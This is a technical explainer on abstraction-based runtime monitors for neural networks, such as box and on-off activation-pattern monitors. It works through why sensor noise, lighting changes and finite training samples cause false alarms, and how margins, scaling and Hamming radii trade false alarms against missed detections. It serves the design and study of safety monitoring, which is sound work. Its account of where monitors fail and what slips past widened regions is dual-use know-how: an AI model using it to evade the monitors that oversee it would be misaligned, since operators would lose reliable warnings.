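# False alarms from small input perturbations in abstraction-based neural network monitors, and how to build monitors that tolerate them

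## What an abstraction-based monitor checks and what its warning means

An abstraction-based monitor is a program that runs beside a trained neural network and warns when the network's internal activity on a new input falls outside the region that the training data occupied. It is needed because a classifier always outputs one of the classes it learned. A network trained without scooters will still assign a scooter to some class, perhaps "car", and perhaps with high confidence. During operation, nobody supplies the correct answer. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, conclude that errors can only be detected indirectly, by using redundant sensors, domain knowledge or consistency over time, or by examining the network's own decision process, as abstraction-based monitors do.

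False alarms are a persistent problem with these monitors. A false alarm is a warning on an input within the conditions the system was designed for (its operational design domain). Sensor noise or a small change in lighting can cause one. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) reports that a monitor issued warnings on a laboratory race track even though the vehicle was inside its domain and nothing unusual was happening. He gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate too high for autonomous driving.

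### Layers and the monitored layer

A feed-forward network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, with one number per neuron. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The monitor is added after training has set the weights, when they no longer change.

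The monitor reads one hidden layer, called the monitored layer. The part of the network from the input up to that layer is a function $f$. It maps an input $x$ to its feature vector $f(x) = (v_1, \dots, v_d)$, which lists the activation values of the layer's $d$ neurons.

Designers usually monitor a layer close to the output, because late layers have few neurons and respond to high-level features. Nobody can describe "all images of ordinary roads" compactly as a set of pixel values. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) explicitly assumes that, at late layers, inputs of the same class give similar values and inputs of different classes give different ones. The usefulness of these monitors depends on this assumption, but their guarantee does not.

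There is some evidence that monitoring early layers helps detect gross changes in the input but adds noise when the difference is one of meaning. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a method related to the monitors below that gives a graded score. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the tests started with the last hidden layer alone and added progressively earlier ones. With three additional layers per block of the network, AUROC rose from 83.5% to 90.0% against very different images (digits, textures), but fell from 79.6% to 77.1% against photographs that resembled the training data.

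Late layers also have a drawback, because a network discards information that its task does not require. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a driving network that output the car's next waypoint and orientation. They trained a small classifier on its late-layer values to tell whether there was traffic in the adjacent lanes, and it did little better than chance. A monitor at such a layer would presumably also fail to detect that traffic.

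### Building the record

Cheng gives a construction that covers all the basic monitors. It starts with an empty record, passes each training input through the network, applies an abstraction function to the input's feature vector, and merges the result into the record. The monitors differ only in the abstraction function and the merging rule. The construction produces an accepted region, the set of feature vectors for which the monitor gives no warning. This region contains every recorded feature vector and, because the abstraction discards detail, many others.

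**The box monitor** stores two numbers per neuron, a minimum $L_j$ and a maximum $U_j$. They start at $+\infty$ and $-\infty$, so that the first input sets both, and each further feature vector updates them:

$$L_j \leftarrow \min(L_j, v_j), \qquad U_j \leftarrow \max(U_j, v_j).$$

In operation, the monitor warns if any neuron $j$ has $v_j < L_j$ or $v_j > U_j$. The record holds $2d$ numbers regardless of the size of the training set, and a check takes at most $2d$ comparisons.

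Henzinger and colleagues give a toy example with a two-neuron layer. Five training inputs of one class have the feature vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The box is therefore [0, 0.04] for the first neuron and [0.27, 0.39] for the second. A new input at (0.03, 0.35) passes. An input at (0.05, 0.35) triggers a warning because the first neuron exceeds 0.04, even though the second is well within its range. The box treats each neuron separately, so an input at (0.04, 0.39) also passes, although no training input had both values at once.

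Two groups developed this monitor independently. Henzinger and colleagues wanted to detect objects of unknown classes, while Cheng and colleagues, who worked with the driving network, wanted to prove properties of its steering. A proof that covers every possible image is infeasible, but a proof that starts from a box of late-layer values is feasible. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 over the training data, the proof assumes that they stay in that range, and the monitor checks this assumption while the car drives. In this setting, a warning also means that the safety proof does not cover the current input, even if the scene is ordinary.

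**The on-off monitor** comes from Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. Its abstraction function compares each neuron with a threshold $c_j$ and keeps a single bit:

$$b_j = 1 \text{ if } v_j > c_j, \qquad b_j = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With ReLU neurons the natural threshold is zero, so each bit records whether a neuron is active. The monitor stores the set of all bit patterns that occurred in training, merges records by set union, and warns when a new input's pattern is not in the set. Suppose a four-neuron layer gives (0.8, 0, 2.1, 0) on a training input, which is stored as 1010. A new input at (50, 0, 0.01, 0) has the same pattern, so it passes even though its first value is extreme. An input at (0.8, 0.01, 2.1, 0) has the pattern 1110 and triggers a warning unless some other training input produced that pattern. The box does nearly the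 reverse, since it keeps information about magnitudes but loses which values occurred together.

A layer of 40 neurons allows $2^{40}$ patterns, about a trillion, and a training set of 60,000 images can produce at most 60,000 of them. Monitors usually store and search these observed patterns using a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that represents a set of equal-length bit patterns. A lookup starts at the top node, follows one branch if the bit there is 0 and the other if it is 1, and ends at "in the set" or "not in the set". The BDD merges branches that lead to identical answers and leaves out bits that make no difference. For the set {1000, 1010, 1100, 1110}, for instance, it only needs to check whether the first bit is 1 and the last bit is 0.

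A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, so the hard part is building the diagram and fitting it into memory. The diagram's size depends on the order of the bits, and finding the best order is an NP-complete problem. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit for their on-off monitor at around 200 neurons, but Henzinger and colleagues ran out of 8 GB of memory on a layer of 84. On a layer of 40, they needed 48 seconds to build the on-off monitor and 17 seconds to check 10,000 images. A box monitor that read four layers took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check the images. One remedy is to monitor fewer neurons. For their traffic-sign network, the inventors of the on-off monitor kept only the quarter of the 84 neurons with the most influence on the class in question. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes another remedy, which is to store the patterns in a plain array instead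 of a diagram and compare them in parallel on a graphics processor.

### One record for all classes, or one for each

The loop above uses every training input to build a single record, which is the only option for a network without classes, such as one that outputs waypoints. For a classifier, the builder can instead make one record per class, and in operation the monitor uses only the record for the class that the network has just predicted. Both *Outside the Box* and the original on-off monitor work this way.

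In the toy example, the second class has four feature vectors, with a box of [0.30, 0.52] by [0.45, 0.51]. A single record for both classes would be [0, 0.52] by [0.27, 0.51], which includes a lot of empty space between them. A new input at (0.2, 0.4) falls in that space, so the single record accepts it, while both class records reject it. Suppose the network assigns another input to the first class, but its features are at (0.40, 0.48), exactly where a training input of the second class lay. The single record accepts this input too. The per-class monitor warns because the features lie outside the first class's box, and here the warning indicates a mismatch between the features and the network's decision.

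For plain monitors built from the same inputs, each class record lies inside the single record, so the per-class monitor gives every warning the single record gives and adds more, both correct and false. Each class record is also built from fewer inputs. On a German traffic-sign benchmark with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, Henzinger and colleagues found that they had too little data for their boxes to stabilize, and they had to use coarser boxes and enlarge them.

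### What a warning asserts

The monitor gives no warning on any input that was used to build its record, as long as the network is the same. The input's values helped set the minima and maxima, or its pattern is in the stored set, and later merges can only enlarge the record. This is a theorem and needs no assumption about how the data are distributed. It still holds when the record is widened in the usual ways, with a margin around the box or a Hamming radius (a tolerated number of differing bits) around the patterns, since these only add to the accepted region.

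It follows from the theorem that a warning from a box monitor means at least one neuron has a value lower or higher than any recorded input gave it. A warning from an on-off monitor means no recorded input produced the same pattern. If the monitor keeps separate records for each class, only recorded inputs of the predicted class count. Cheng and colleagues call the result a "sure guarantee", as opposed to the probabilistic ones that statistical learning offers, and argue that it makes such a monitor easier to certify. That may be so, but the guarantee is only about the training data and doesn't establish whether a departure from that data matters on the road.

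A plain box monitor can warn about an input whose features are very near those of a training input. In the toy example, (0.041, 0.30) triggers a warning although the recorded vector (0.04, 0.30) is only 0.001 away. So when Cheng says a warning implies that no training input is "close", as defined by the features, "close" cannot mean within a small distance for a plain box. Robust monitors are meant to give the word a definite distance by building the record from bounds on how much small perturbations can change the features.

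The guarantee covers the inputs that went into the record, which may be fewer than the training set. Both per-class designs leave out training inputs that the network misclassifies. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of this exclusion with a simple box monitor over 54 combinations of test data and network. Leaving the misclassified inputs out raised the average share of wrong predictions that drew a warning from 0.75 to 0.77. The share of warnings that fell on wrong predictions stayed at 0.68 to two decimals, though a paired test found a slight loss. The gain was modest, but it came from removing very few points. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Removing a few points can matter because a single outlier can stretch a box a long way.

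The absence of a warning proves little about the prediction, because the accepted region contains combinations that no training input produced, and an object of an unknown class can produce one of them. A warning doesn't prove an error either. Both failures occurred in the first experiments with the on-off monitor. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the monitor without any tolerance warned on 7.66% of the validation images, and the network had misclassified 10.70% of those. The network's overall error rate was 1.19%. Per 10,000 images, the monitor therefore gave 766 warnings, 82 of them on misclassified images, and missed 37 of the network's 119 errors.

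How many of the 766 warnings were false alarms depends on the definition. Under Cheng's definition, a warning inside the intended operating conditions, all of them were. Henzinger and colleagues count only warnings on correct predictions, which would give 684. The definitions reflect two different jobs for a monitor, flagging unfamiliar inputs and flagging wrong predictions. Guérin and colleagues show that doing the first well does not ensure the second. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs by looking up which test images were unfamiliar. When those images showed unknown classes, the median share of errors the detector caught was still below 0.93, because networks also err on familiar inputs. When the images were only altered, the detector rejected correct predictions. At one level of added brightness, the network still classified 80% of the images correctly, and a detector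 that rejected every altered image would have discarded all of those correct predictions.

### Detectors that compute a score

Most other detectors of unfamiliar inputs compute a number and compare it with a threshold, which, as *Monitizer* (2024), a tool for designing and comparing monitors, stresses, somebody has to tune. The simplest number is softmax confidence. The softmax function turns the network's outputs $o_1, \dots, o_K$ into positive values that sum to one,

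$$\sigma_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{o_j}},$$

and the detector warns when the largest of them is too low. The trouble is that networks are often confident about nonsense. For their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, and around 4,000 came back as some digit with a confidence between 0.95 and 1. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a softmax threshold $\alpha$ is itself a kind of box, placed on the output layer with the range $[\alpha, 1]$ for the predicted class and no limits elsewhere. A person chooses that boundary, where a box monitor takes its boundary from the data.

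The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), reads hidden layers as these monitors do, but it fits a Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors of each class. The score of a feature vector $z$ is its distance to the nearest class mean $\mu_c$,

$$\min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c),$$

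where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the neurons vary together. All classes share one $\Sigma$, because, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains, single classes usually have too few examples for a stable estimate. The method accounts for correlations that a box ignores. In exchange it assumes a shape that the features may not have, and it gives up the guarantee for training inputs unless someone sets the threshold high enough to cover them all. The one-neuron version makes this plain: a rule that accepts values within three standard deviations of the mean rejects about 0.3% of Gaussian data by design, some 180 warnings on a training set of 60,000.

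Neither approach performs best in every test. Yahiaoui and colleagues turned the box test into a score by counting the values that fall outside their ranges. For a network trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset and tested against very different images, the box score reached an AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 90.7% for softmax confidence and 89.7% for the Mahalanobis detector. For a 200-class set of larger photographs, tested against images that resembled them, softmax confidence reached 83.3%, the box score 79.9% and the Mahalanobis detector 61.9%.

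## Why a slight change in the input triggers a false alarm

Abstraction-based monitors give false alarms for two reasons. The first is finite sampling. The training set holds only some of the inputs the system will meet, so an ordinary new input can push a neuron's value slightly outside the range recorded in training. The second is perturbation. Noise or a change in lighting alters an input that resembles a training input, and its feature vector moves outside the accepted region. More training data slowly reduces sampling alarms, but it reduces perturbation alarms only if the added data contain the same noise and lighting.

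### Ordinary inputs outside the recorded range

Consider one neuron, with its values on $n$ training inputs and on one new input. Suppose the $n+1$ values are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could appear is equally likely. This holds, for example, when all the inputs are independent draws from the same source. Suppose also that the values have a continuous distribution, so that no two are equal. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), each value then has the same chance of taking any rank. The new value is the largest with probability $1/(n+1)$ and the smallest with the same probability, and the box monitor warns in exactly these two cases:

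$$P(\text{new value outside } [L_j, U_j]) = \frac{2}{n+1}.$$

With 1,000 training inputs, the probability that a future value falls outside the range is about 0.2%, whatever the shape of the distribution. This is an average over possible training sets, and about one set in twenty leaves more than 0.47% of future values outside the range.

A rate of 0.2% sounds harmless, but the monitor warns if any neuron leaves its range. For $d$ independent neurons the probability of a warning is

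$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{n+1}\right)^{d},$$

which comes to about 15.5% for 84 neurons and 1,000 training inputs. Nothing has disturbed these inputs. They come from the same source as the training data, and roughly one in six or seven still triggers an alarm. Getting down to 1%, the rate that Cheng considers too high for driving, would take about 16,700 training inputs, and a monitor with one record per class would need that many for every class. It is no surprise, then, that the traffic-sign boxes of Henzinger and colleagues had not stabilized.

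Neurons in the same layer are rarely independent, and correlation between them usually lowers the false-alarm rate. If all 84 neurons rose and fell together, an input that was extreme for one would be extreme for all, and the rate would fall back to 0.2%. In the worst case, no input would ever leave two ranges at once, and the individual rates would add up to 16.8%. Assuming independence gives a figure close to that.

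ReLU also reduces false alarms, because a neuron that gave zero on at least one training input has a recorded minimum of zero, and no later value can fall below that. Such a neuron can trigger a warning only by exceeding its maximum, so its rate drops to at most $1/(n+1)$. With 84 independent neurons of this kind, the monitor would warn on about 8% of ordinary inputs instead of 15.5%. But Cheng and colleagues point out in their tutorial that, within a single class, some neurons stay above zero on every input. These neurons can still cross either limit. A neuron that never activates on a class has the range [0, 0], so any positive value triggers a warning. If the monitor reads values before the ReLU, they can be negative, so the minimum is no longer fixed at zero.

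A builder can estimate the sampling alarm rate, including the effects of correlation and zeros, by counting the training inputs that are the only ones to reach the minimum or maximum of at least one neuron, and dividing by $n$. Each of these inputs would have triggered a warning if the builder had left it out of the record. For the on-off monitor, the corresponding estimate is the share of training inputs whose bit pattern no other training input produced.

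These estimates are probably too low, because the network's weights were fitted only to the training inputs, so training inputs and new inputs are not really exchangeable. For example, the traffic-sign network that Cheng and colleagues used for their first on-off monitor classified 99.98% of its training images correctly but only 96.73% of the validation images. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a standard solution, which is to fit a model on one part of the data and set the limits on another part that was not used for fitting.

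The same experiments indicate how large the sampling problem can be. The stop-sign monitor, which read 21 neurons with no tolerance, found unrecorded patterns on 32.92% of the validation images, even though they had no added noise. The network had misclassified only about a tenth of those flagged images. The monitor for handwritten digits, which had about 6,000 training images per class, did much better.

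Splitting the training data into smaller groups makes the problem worse, since each group has its own minima and maxima. Yahiaoui and colleagues fit one box to each cluster of similar training inputs and set the number of clusters in a class to the square root of its number of images. A class of 500 images gets 22 boxes with about 23 images each. On CIFAR-100, which has classes of this size, adding clusters slightly lowered the score against photographs that resembled the training data, a drop that Yahiaoui and colleagues link to noisy extremes in small clusters. On CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images per class, adding clusters helped.

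More data would remove sampling alarms altogether if it made the abstraction converge. Henzinger and colleagues call an abstraction converged when no further input of a known class can enlarge it, and they show, almost directly from this definition, that a converged monitor never warns on a correct prediction. But nobody can confirm convergence from a finite sample, and for continuous values $2/(n+1)$ stays above zero however large $n$ becomes.

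### Training points on the edge of the box

Perturbation alarms have a geometric cause, and a very small network is enough to show it. The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a first layer with two neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

The second layer is the monitored layer:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2).$$

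There are three training points, A, B and C.

| Point | Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | First layer $(h_1, h_2)$ | Feature vector $(z_1, z_2)$ | Limits it sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.4) | (0.6, 1.4) | (0.8, 2.0) | maximum of $z_2$ |
| B | (0.8, 0.5) | (0.3, 1.3) | (1.0, 1.6) | maximum of $z_1$, minimum of $z_2$ |
| C | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.6, 1.2) | (0.6, 1.8) | minimum of $z_1$ |

The tight box is therefore [0.6, 1.0] for $z_1$ and [1.6, 2.0] for $z_2$. The input (0.78, 0.53) differs from B by 0.02 in one coordinate and 0.03 in the other. Its first-layer values are (0.25, 1.31) and its feature vector is (1.06, 1.56). Both values in the feature vector are outside their ranges, so the monitor warns. If B is an ordinary input and the difference is only sensor noise, this is a false alarm.

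Each face of a tight box touches at least one training point, because some training point supplied the minimum or maximum. The margin at that point is zero, so any change that moves the neuron's value outward, however small, triggers a warning. B is at a corner of the box, so either an increase in $x_2$ or a decrease in $x_1$ triggers one. If small, independent noise is equally likely to raise or lower each coordinate, three out of four disturbed copies of B trigger a warning. For A and C, which each touch one face, half of the disturbed copies do. The average alarm rate over the training set is 58%, and it stays at 58% as the noise shrinks towards zero, dropping to zero only when there is no noise.

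The effect shrinks with more training data, since a box over $d$ neurons has only $2d$ faces, but it does not go away. With 1,000 training inputs and 84 independent neurons that never output zero, about 155 of the inputs touch a face. If noise moves the neurons independently of one another, noise too small to see pushes about 8% of the training set out of the box, even though the false-alarm rate on that set was exactly zero without the noise.

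With ReLU, a neuron that is well below its activation point stays at zero under a small perturbation, so a training point that touches a lower face of the box at zero cannot leave through that face. If the neuron is active on that input, a small perturbation can change its value and move a point on the boundary outside the box.

On-off monitors can also raise false alarms, because a slight change can flip a bit when its neuron lies near the threshold, and the new pattern may be missing from the record. Cheng lists the average of the recorded values as one possible threshold. In the example, the averages are 0.8 for $z_1$ and 1.8 for $z_2$, so the stored patterns are 01 for A, 10 for B and 00 for C. A lies exactly on the threshold of $z_1$, so even the slightest increase in $x_2$ changes its pattern to 11, which no training point produced, and the monitor warns. C lies exactly on the threshold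 of $z_2$, but a slight increase in $x_1$ changes its pattern to 01, which is already stored for A, so the monitor doesn't warn. It also doesn't warn on (0.78, 0.53), which has the same pattern as B, so an input that triggers a false alarm in one kind of monitor may not trigger one in the other.

With the more usual threshold of zero, all three training points have the pattern 11 and none is near a threshold. In a real network, the neurons to worry about are those whose values before the ReLU are positive for some inputs in a class and negative for others, since many ordinary inputs then lie close to zero, where the bit flips.

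### How far a perturbation moves a neuron

At a training point on the edge of the box, only the direction of the movement matters. For all the other inputs the question is whether the neuron moves far enough to reach the edge. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of neuron $j$ with respect to input coordinate $i$, that is, the rate at which the neuron's value changes as that coordinate changes. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ moves the neuron by

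$$v_j(x + \delta) - v_j(x) \approx \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

In a ReLU network, the formula is exact as long as the perturbation switches no neuron on or off, because the network is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) wherever the same neurons are on. Yahiaoui and colleagues base their geometric account of the box monitor on this property.

Suppose each coordinate may change by at most $\Delta$. The sum is largest when every coordinate changes by the full $\Delta$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that all the terms add up:

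$$\text{worst case} = \Delta \sum_i |g_i|.$$

Random noise behaves very differently. If the $\delta_i$ are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the variances of the terms add up, and the total has the standard deviation

$$\text{typical movement} = \sigma \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2},$$

which is $\sigma$ times the Euclidean length of the gradient. Most of the individual changes cancel.

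For images, a worst-case perturbation can move a neuron hundreds of times further than random noise does. If an image has 100,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the neuron's gradient with respect to each pixel has size 0.001, the absolute gradients sum to 100, while their Euclidean length is only 0.316. A worst-case perturbation with $\Delta = 0.01$ then moves the neuron by 1.0, while random noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ typically moves it by 0.003. The ratio is about 316, the square root of the number of pixels. For noise spread evenly between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, whose standard deviation is $\Delta/\sqrt{3}$, the ratio rises to about 548.

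The ratio depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the coordinates. It reaches the square root of the number of coordinates only if the gradient is equally large in all of them, and it falls to 1 if only one coordinate has a nonzero gradient. The ratio is 1 in the running example, because for inputs with $x_1 > x_2 > 0$ the network reduces to $z_1 = 2x_2$ and $z_2 = 2x_1$. Each neuron therefore moves by at most $2\Delta$ in the worst case and by $2\sigma$ under random noise. In the false alarm near B, $x_2$ changed by 0.03 and $z_1$ by 0.06.

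A change in lighting falls in between. If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount $b$, the neuron moves by $b \sum_i g_i$. If the positive and negative gradients cancel out, the neuron doesn't move. If 55% of the gradients are positive, the sum in the image example is 10, so a brightening of 0.01 moves the neuron by 0.1. That is about 32 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size per pixel, although a person might not notice either change.

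Lighting also affects many inputs at once and in the same direction. Suppose a change of light shifts each of 84 independent neurons by 1% of the width of its range, which is not unusual, and that values are spread evenly over the range. Each neuron then leaves its range on 1% of inputs, and at least one neuron does so, triggering a warning, on about 57% of inputs. Real activations tend to be less common near the ends of the range, which would lower this figure, perhaps by a lot.

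### Why the race track exposed the problem

Cheng reports that earlier monitors had proved useful on well-engineered datasets such as MNIST and the German traffic signs. On a laboratory race track, where a network turned camera images into waypoints for a real vehicle, his plain monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.62% even in its best configuration. He attributes the false alarms both to the training data, which were only a finite sample of the operational design domain, and to randomness in the data collection, because the light changed slightly during the day.

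He notes that the training set was nevertheless good enough to build the perception unit. A network can steer well by interpolating between its examples, so it doesn't much matter whether one particular image is among them. But the limits of a box depend entirely on the most extreme values, which are among the least stable statistics of a sample.

Builders already tried to reduce sampling alarms by using a validation set to enlarge the abstraction. Cheng found that this was not enough on the track. He attributes the failure to aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness inherent in the process. A likely reason is that validation images from the same recording sessions were taken in the same light as the training images, so enlarging the region to fit them adds little coverage of new conditions. In the terms of the earlier calculation, images from a later session are not exchangeable with the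 recorded ones. A benchmark cannot reveal this problem if its training and validation images come from one collection.

The explanation is plausible, but Cheng does not report how many alarms came from lighting and how many from the limited sample. False alarms had always occurred on the benchmarks too, as the stop-sign monitor shows, but the track results cast doubt on the usual remedy.

### Just outside the region or far outside it

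Henzinger and colleagues sort false alarms by the feature vector's distance from the region to decide which remedy to try. If the vector lies just outside the region, the abstraction is too tight, and enlarging it should help. If the vector lies far outside, the network has processed the input in a way that never occurred during training, and the remedy is more training data. The second conclusion relies on their assumption that late-layer values represent the input well.

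They do not define "close". One possible measure is the number of values outside their ranges, which Yahiaoui and colleagues use as their score. Another is their exceedance distance, which adds up how far outside those values are. The two measures can rank inputs differently. In the running example, the false alarm at (0.78, 0.53) has a count of 2 and a distance of 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. The input (2.0, 0.4), which resembles no training point, has the feature vector (0.8, 4.0), with a count of only 1 but a distance of 2.0. The distance is clearly the better measure for this diagnosis.

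Raw distances are hard to compare between neurons with different scales, so one simple correction is to divide each distance by the width of that neuron's range. The input near B that caused the false alarm then exceeds its limits by 15% and 10% of the width, and the strange input exceeds its limit by 500%.

Dividing the exceedance by the sum of absolute gradients is more informative when a particular perturbation is suspected of causing the alarm. To first order, the result is the smallest change per coordinate that could have moved the neuron from its limit to the observed value. Near B it is 0.06/2 = 0.03, the actual change in $x_2$. In the image example, an exceedance of 0.1 gives 0.001, so a tiny perturbation could explain the alarm if every pixel changed in the worst direction. Random noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.32, a third of the brightness range, to typically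 move the neuron that far. The same alarm is therefore close to the region when measured by worst-case perturbation, but far from it when measured by sensor noise.

None of this can establish that an alarm is false. An unfamiliar object can produce a feature vector just outside the box, and enlarging the box would then hide it. Someone first has to look at the input and decide whether it belongs to the intended operating conditions. This is not always easy because, as Cheng and colleagues note in their tutorial, the operational design domain is often incompletely specified and given only implicitly, by the dataset. If the dataset contains no images taken at dusk, we cannot tell from it whether dusk is outside the domain or was missed during data collection.

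In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on medical exam questions and put boxes around clusters of its feature vectors to reject questions outside its competence. They tested the monitor on paraphrased medical questions, which it should have accepted. It rejected 64.4% of them when the boxes were widened by 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, 45.4% at 0.4, 16% at 0.8 and 9% at 1. So about 86% of the false alarms at the tightest setting came from feature vectors near the border of a box, within one standard deviation of it in every coordinate.

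A paraphrase barely changes a question's meaning, but it can replace most of the words, and no bound $\Delta$ on individual coordinates describes it. Some of these alarms may also be sampling alarms, since Wu and colleagues do not report how often the monitor rejected the same questions in their original wording.

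## Widening the accepted region with margins and held-out data

The simplest remedy for false alarms is to enlarge the accepted region. This needs no retraining and usually means choosing one number. As long as the change only adds to the region, recorded inputs still never trigger a warning. However, some unfamiliar inputs fall in the added space, and the monitor misses them.

### A fixed margin around each range

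In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues add a small positive constant $\delta$ on both sides of each recorded range, so that the monitor stays silent when every neuron satisfies

$$L_j - \delta \le v_j \le U_j + \delta.$$

A warning now means at least one neuron is more than $\delta$ away from every value it took on the recorded inputs. This defines "close" by a specific distance, but that distance is measured at the monitored layer, whereas sensor noise acts on the input.

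In the small two-input network used earlier, a change of at most $\Delta$ in each input coordinate moves each neuron by at most $2\Delta$, so a margin of 0.06 covers input changes of up to 0.03. The box grows from [0.6, 1.0] by [1.6, 2.0] to [0.54, 1.06] by [1.54, 2.06], and the false alarm at (1.06, 1.56) disappears. In a real network, the sensitivity varies from input to input, so guaranteeing that a margin is large enough requires perturbation bounds, which are limits on how far each neuron can move under any allowed input change.

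Without such bounds, the builder has to tune $\delta$ on data, and a single value rarely suits all neurons. A margin of 0.1 more than triples a range of [0, 0.04] but barely changes a range of [0, 50]. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling their margins with each coordinate's standard deviation. They compare detectors using FPR95, which conventionally means setting the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measuring the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. This threshold is reasonable for comparing detectors but a poor target for operation, because it rejects 5% of familiar inputs. On a camera system that runs at 10 frames per second, that means one false alarm every two seconds on average.

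Widening the box can also make safety proofs harder. A proof that starts from the box must cover the margin too, and a property that holds on the tight box may fail on the wider one. For their driving network, Cheng and colleagues found that even tight boxes were often too loose for useful proofs.

### Scaling the box outward

A builder can instead scale each range in proportion to its width. Let $c_j$ be the midpoint of neuron $j$'s range and $h_j$ half its width. With an enlargement factor $\gamma$, the monitor stays silent when

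$$|v_j - c_j| \le (1+\gamma)\, h_j \quad \text{for every neuron } j.$$

The smallest factor at which the box accepts an input $x$ is

$$s(x) = \max_j \frac{|v_j - c_j|}{h_j} - 1.$$

Inputs inside the tight box have a score of zero or less. In the running example, both half-widths are 0.2 and the midpoints are 0.8 and 1.8. The false alarm at (1.06, 1.56) has a score of 0.30, so the box must grow by 30% to accept it. The input that resembled no training point, at (0.8, 4.0), has a score of 10.

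Henzinger and colleagues compute this number for every test input outside the boxes, plot false alarms and detections against the factor, and let the user pick a point on the curve. On MNIST, with a network trained on five of the ten digits, a factor of 0.09 removed all false alarms, which they count only on correct predictions. Their text defines the factor as a ratio of total distances, but 0.09 would then shrink the box, so the figure makes sense only as an added 9%. They appear to have chosen the factor using the same test images on which they counted the alarms, so new images could still cause false alarms. They enlarged the traffic-sign boxes by 10%. These early results come from small images and small classifiers, and nothing suggests that 9% or 10% is a good default elsewhere.

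Scaling has two side effects that a builder should check for. A neuron that stayed at zero throughout training has a half-width of zero, so scaling cannot widen its range, and it needs a small fixed margin as well. For a ReLU neuron with the range [0, $U$], half of the added width lies below zero, where no value can fall, so an enlargement of 9% raises the maximum by only 4.5%.

The builder can also merge the held-out inputs into the record, as if they were training data. Henzinger and colleagues did this with the test images of the known classes, which necessarily eliminated the false alarms on those images. Detection of unknown classes often barely changed, which suggests that the boxes grew mostly in directions where unknown objects did not lie. But after merging, the builder has no data left to estimate how many false alarms remain on new inputs.

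### Accepting nearby on-off patterns

The natural way to widen an on-off monitor's accepted region is to increase the Hamming radius, the number of neurons in which a new pattern may differ from a recorded one. The monitor then warns only when the new pattern differs from every recorded pattern in more than that number of neurons.

Cheng and colleagues build the larger set with existential quantification, which most BDD software offers. Quantifying a bit adds a copy of each stored pattern with that bit flipped, so the bit no longer affects whether a pattern is accepted. For example, if the stored set is {001}, quantifying the first bit gives {001, 101}, the second gives {001, 011} and the third gives {001, 000}. The union of these sets, {000, 001, 011, 101}, contains every pattern within one bit of 001. Repeating the step on this union gives radius 2, which accepts every three-bit pattern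 except 110.

On a layer of 40 neurons, each recorded pattern has 40 neighbours at a distance of one bit and another 780 at a distance of two. Adding these patterns may enlarge the diagram, but the limit on lookup time stays the same. A monitor that stores its patterns in an array can count the differing bits directly, so the builder can change the radius without rebuilding anything. Leaving a neuron out of the monitor also widens the accepted region, and is equivalent to quantifying its bit for all patterns at once.

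To choose the radius, Cheng and colleagues increase it step by step on a validation set until an unrecorded pattern is likely to indicate a misclassification, but they don't give a number for "likely". From their figures and the MNIST network's error rate of 1.19%, we can calculate how many errors the monitor caught at each radius. The last two columns are based on this calculation.

| Hamming radius | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Images flagged although correct | Share of all errors caught |
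|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 6.84% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 1.57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 0.41% | 16% |

The last column shows that the monitor caught more than two thirds of the network's errors at radius 0 but fewer than one in six at radius 2. Radius 2 still looks best in the second and third columns, because the monitor rarely gives a warning and almost a third of its warnings are for errors. The tuning rule favours a large radius because it is based only on the quality of the warnings and does not count the errors that no longer trigger one.

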